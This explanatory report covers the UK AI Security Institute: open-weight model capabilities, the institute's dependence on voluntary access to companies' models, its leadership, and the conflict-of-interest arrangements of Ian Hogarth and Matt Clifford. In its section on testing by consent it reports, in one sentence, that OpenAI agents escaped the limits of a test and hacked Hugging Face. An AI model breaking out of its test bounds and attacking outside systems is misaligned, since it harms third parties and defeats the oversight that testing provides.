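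More recently, the AI Security Institute compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. It found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards on a closed model therefore give only temporary protection, because someone who wants the same abilities without the safeguards can wait for an open model to catch up.

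In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) described what they saw as the larger danger. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that they were highly uncertain. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

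Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. The government has put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but that announcement does not give the institute's share.

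### Testing by consent

The institute still depends on companies to give it access to their models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the institute "highly effective" but point out that it has no legal power to make anyone share a model, and that only legislation could change this.

Events in 2026 made the weakness obvious. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Onwurah, writing to the AI minister for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In late September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. Stan reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) that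 Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

The Trump administration changed its mind in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported, and the institute regained access after 17 days. The interruption was short, but it came just as companies were releasing several new models, and the institute could do little except wait.

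Defenders of the voluntary system can cite Beaumont, who says developers keep working with the institute because its tests are rigorous. Companies that cooperate may also explain how they built a model and help fix its faults, which a reluctant company would not do. In May 2024 Hogarth said the Sunak government was not legislating because premature or overly broad rules could damage innovation in a fast-moving field.

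A British law might not have helped in September. Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to American organisations, so a rule about products on sale in Britain would not have applied to it, and a wider rule would have left the company facing conflicting demands from two governments. A law would be more useful against a company that wanted to sell a model in Britain but refused to let it be examined first. The voluntary promises offer no protection in that case, and a company has most reason to refuse when it expects bad results.

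Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help British firms become trusted testers of AI and to research ways of checking what AI agents have done. They also warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly.

### Who runs it now

Ilott moved up in August 2025 to oversee AI policy at DSIT, including the institute. Beaumont served as interim director from October 2025 and returned to GCHQ in the summer of 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) names Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, as the new director. Like Hogarth, he had taken a start-up through Y Combinator. Nate Burnikell, the original taskforce's head of safety, became chief strategy officer. UKTN also describes DSIT as "now scrapped", though at the end of November the institute's website still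 listed the institute as part of DSIT.

Hogarth's own position is harder to establish. DSIT's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, lists three consecutive periods as chair: from 12 June 2023 to 11 December 2024, from 11 December 2024 to 9 February 2025, and from 10 February to 9 December 2025. Some biography websites say he left in February 2025, probably because they mistook the end of the second period for a departure. The third period began the next day, under the institute's new name.

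The register does not show what happened after December 2025, because DSIT last updated it in February of that year. But the institute's website still listed Hogarth as chair in June 2026. The page was fairly recent, since it also listed Beaumont, who had arrived in October 2025 and was still interim director. The most likely explanation is that ministers extended Hogarth's term and did not update the register.

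In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, chief technology officer since 2024, would give up that job for personal reasons and become vice-chair (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The announcement does not name the chair. The government does not appear to have published a renewal of Hogarth's term or the name of a successor, so he was probably still chair in mid-2026, but it is unconfirmed whether he still was in December.

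## How private investments were separated from public office

When Hogarth became chair in June 2023, he owned shares in companies whose models the taskforce might test and in others that might sell it services. He also planned to remain a partner at Plural, his venture fund. His work in office could change the value of his investments, since a bad test result could drive away a company's customers and a government contract could bring it money. He would also learn about AI models before their release, which would be useful to any technology investor.

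Sarah Munby, then permanent secretary (the most senior civil servant) at DSIT, reviewed his holdings and signed an agreement with him. According to DSIT's register of his outside interests, the agreement took effect on 14 June, two days after his first term began. DSIT has published a summary of the agreement but not its text.

### The sales and their price

Hogarth agreed not to hold investments directly related to the taskforce's work. The UK government's announcement of his appointment listed companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them as examples. Four of his investments fell within the taskforce's scope. Anthropic and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, built models. Conjecture worked on alignment, and Lakera sold software that protects AI systems from attack.

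Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British company that does AI work for government departments, although officials had judged it out of scope. DSIT gives no reason for this sale, but Faculty was a plausible supplier to the taskforce, and selling the stake prevented any suspicion that he was profiting from a contract.

He seems to have kept his shares in Stability AI, since DSIT still refers to his "shareholding" there and says he has arranged to receive no personal gain from it. DSIT does not describe the arrangements, though he might, for example, have promised any proceeds to charity. It also does not explain why he did not sell, but shares in a private company are often hard to sell because they don't trade on an exchange and the company may restrict who can buy them.

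Selling takes time, and a chair who is waiting to sell has a reason to want the price to rise. The agreement therefore fixed the price of each stake at its June 2023 value, regardless of when the sale took place. To use invented numbers, suppose Hogarth's stake in a company was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £250,000 when he sold it the following March. The buyer would pay £100,000 and keep the £150,000 gain. Neither Hogarth nor the Treasury would receive any of that gain, even if the taskforce's work had helped to cause it.

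If the company did badly and the stake fell to £60,000, the published rule would still set the price at £100,000, which no ordinary buyer would pay. Matt Clifford, another investor who advised the government on AI, later had to sell his shares in Faculty on slightly different terms. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* sets the price at "no more than" the shares' value on the day he signed, so he would bear any loss. Under either version, the seller still has a reason to hope that the company stays healthy until the sale is complete.

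Clifford's terms suggested valuing a private company's shares at its most recent valuation or, if there had been none in the previous 12 months, at a price that he and the company worked out and discussed with DSIT. The department has not published the method it used for Hogarth, but the rule probably cost him a good deal of money, because Anthropic is now worth many times what it was in 2023.

### Recusals and confidential information

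At the institute, Hogarth agreed to recuse himself from decisions about buying from companies in which he had a financial interest. The published summary has no similar rule about testing, presumably because he was not supposed to own shares in any company whose models the institute would test. That reasoning applies only after the sales were complete, which may have taken months. On 19 October 2023 Munby (2023) wrote that she and Hogarth "are putting in place appropriate mitigations" for each holding. By then Anthropic had promised the taskforce access to its models, and the Bletchley summit was two weeks away. The main protection during this period was the fixed price, which meant Hogarth could not gain if the shares he was selling rose in value.

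Hogarth continued his normal work at Plural but agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also agreed to give up any direct economic interest in those companies. The second promise matters because a partner who stays out of a decision can still profit from it through his share of the fund's gains.

Funds in which Hogarth is a minority passive investor, owning a small part and having no say in what the fund buys, are an exception. Such an investor cannot steer the fund towards a company that the institute is about to praise, and usually cannot sell his holding in just one of the dozens of companies a fund owns. He still gains if that company does well. For example, a hypothetical investor who owns 0.5% of a fund that owns 2% of a £1 billion company has an indirect stake of £100,000. DSIT's summary includes no limit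 on the size of such stakes for Hogarth. Clifford's terms froze his interest in any fund through which he held more than an estimated £2,500 in a single company.

Hogarth also promised not to share non-public information from his role with outside interests, but the summary does not mention using that information himself. He could not tell his partners at Plural, for example, that an unreleased model was unusually good at writing software. It would be much harder to keep him from thinking of that model when Plural considered investing in a start-up that sold programming tools. The recusal might not apply, because the start-up could be outside the institute's scope.

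Clifford accepted stricter terms than Hogarth when he became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI in January 2025. He had to stay out of investment decisions at Entrepreneur First, the start-up investor he co-founded, during the appointment and for ten weeks afterwards. When the appointment ended, he had to discuss with the permanent secretary what inside information he still had. His job concerned policy for the whole AI industry, which may explain the difference. For Hogarth, Munby pointed to the standard business appointment rules, which govern the work people take up after leaving government.

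In 2023 the government had also promised regular checks as the taskforce's scope changed. The institute took on crimes such as child sexual abuse in February 2025, when Hogarth was a director of Unitary, the online-safety company. DSIT updated his register that month but did not add a recusal for Unitary. There is no public record of whether officials considered a possible conflict. Unitary could work on a similar problem without selling to the institute, so the overlap does not prove that there was one.

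### What the public could find out

Hogarth's promise to sell was public from the start, and Tech Monitor reported it in June 2023, but the names of the companies were not public at first. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records a hearing on 12 September at which Hogarth appeared with Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy. Hogarth stressed how much more powerful AI would become with more computing power, while Brooks thought this focus overlooked the progress of smaller developers.

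Ten days after the hearing, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Munby how DSIT was handling Hogarth's conflicts. Munby summarised the approach and offered to meet, but refused to publish the signed statement because it was "commercially sensitive". DSIT first published the register on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after Hogarth took office. Eleven days later Stowell wrote to Munby again, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the official list of the inquiry's papers.

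The register lists the five AI companies discussed above, Hogarth's directorships and his spouse's job running Supercritical, a carbon-removal start-up. It omits the size of his stakes, the buyers, the sale dates and the investments that officials judged to be out of scope. Hogarth usually invested small sums as an angel, so the stakes may have been worth little at first, but outsiders cannot check this. The buyers' names matter because, under the pricing rule, any later gains went to the buyers. There is no evidence that Hogarth sold to anyone close to him, but publishing the names would have shown whether he did.

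Commercial sensitivity is a reasonable ground for keeping prices secret but a weaker one for withholding company names, since DSIT published a list of Clifford's six funds and 40 direct investments, including the Faculty stake he had since sold. The list included a Plural fund and Phasecraft, which Hogarth chairs. Clifford also sat on the institute's advisory board, so one of Hogarth's advisers in government had money in Hogarth's private businesses.

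DSIT (2024) keeps a collection of such registers, but in June 2026 the latest version for Hogarth was still from February 2025. Any investments he made or sold between those dates are therefore missing from the public record.

The government has been more open about at least one later appointment. In August 2026 its Sovereign AI fund published *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman*, which describes how officials chose Ashman as managing partner from more than 60 candidates, without ministers taking part. Hogarth, by contrast, was a direct ministerial appointee. DSIT describes such appointments as usually short-term and advisory, which fits a temporary taskforce better than a permanent institute.

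### Arguments over appointing an investor

The harshest early criticism came from *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a report by The Citizens, a non-profit that investigates technology and democracy. It called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" and argued that large technology companies gained when officials worried about distant catastrophes and neglected present harms. But it said little about Hogarth himself. It quoted the government's statement that he and DSIT were responsible for dealing with his conflicts, and asked whether the same applied to everyone else.

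Its main targets were Clifford and three researchers. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal had received millions of dollars from Google, and David Krueger had taken grants from funders linked to effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good and pays for much research on AI risk. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an article based on the investigation, reported that DSIT did not reply when asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI or what its conflicts policy meant in practice.

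Hogarth's conflict of interest was the more direct one. He would have made money from a rise in Anthropic's shares, whereas a researcher whose university institute once received a grant from Google does not get richer when Google's shares rise. The campaigners could say little about Hogarth's conflict because DSIT had not yet named the companies.

The investigation also inadvertently illustrates the best argument for appointing someone like Hogarth. People who understand advanced AI have usually worked for AI companies, invested in them, or accepted research money from them or from people with strong views about them. If every such link were disqualifying, the government would have had very few candidates. Hogarth also knew how investors and founders think, which is useful when asking companies for access they are free to refuse. And the government could make him sell his shares, but it could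 not make a former employee give up friendships or a researcher give up beliefs.

That is a good reason to appoint an investor, but it does not explain why the public had to wait sixteen months for the details. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024) covered conflicts of interest. Computer Weekly's *AI* reported the committee's concern that even perceived conflicts undermine confidence in the government's work. The law firm Wiggin's *Generative AI* adds that the committee expected the problem to matter more as ministers brought in more people from the private sector.

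Confidence mattered particularly in Anthropic's case. Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) reported that the government signed up the company to work with it in February 2025, when it renamed the institute. If Hogarth had kept his shares, the chair of the government's AI testing body would have partly owned a company the government was doing business with.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

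Clifford's conflict of interest could not be removed by selling an investment. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, since July 2022. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he intended to join Anthropic. According to the science minister's letter to MPs (McDonald, 2026), officials judged the conflict manageable and agreed terms with him in August. He would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use information from ARIA to help it.

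Anthropic announced on 2 September that Clifford would manage its international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. Figueiredo (2026) reported the company's defence that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided how to spend money on programmes (*Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford announced his resignation as ARIA's chair on 7 September, writing that he did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from the agency's work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

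Recusal would have been difficult to apply. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) notes that ARIA had a commercial licence with Anthropic, but the larger difficulty was what Clifford knew about other companies. *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (Darling, 2026) argues that an ARIA chair sees confidential information about British start-ups that Anthropic might want to buy, and Anthropic had recently bought several. Even if Clifford left the room whenever the board discussed Anthropic, he could still learn a great deal that was useful to his employer.

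Hogarth already had his investments when he took office, and he sold the ones that conflicted most directly with it. Clifford took a full-time job at Anthropic while in office, which he could not sell off like shares and which meant he owed the company his loyalty as well as having a financial interest in its success. Hogarth's partnership at Plural is closer to Clifford's position than his old shareholdings were, because it is also continuing work for a private employer with its own interests. But Plural does not build the models that the institute tests, and its conflicts arise mainly through particular companies in its portfolio, so recusal is more workable.

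MPs also learned much more about Clifford's arrangements, and much sooner. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced his job, McDonald sent them the terms on which Clifford would remain interim chair until 6 November. The terms barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic during that time and required ARIA to report to the government every two weeks on how it was applying them. Onwurah had asked whether any conflict was too serious for recusal to solve. McDonald did not give an example, but he asked his officials to look at ways to strengthen the process.
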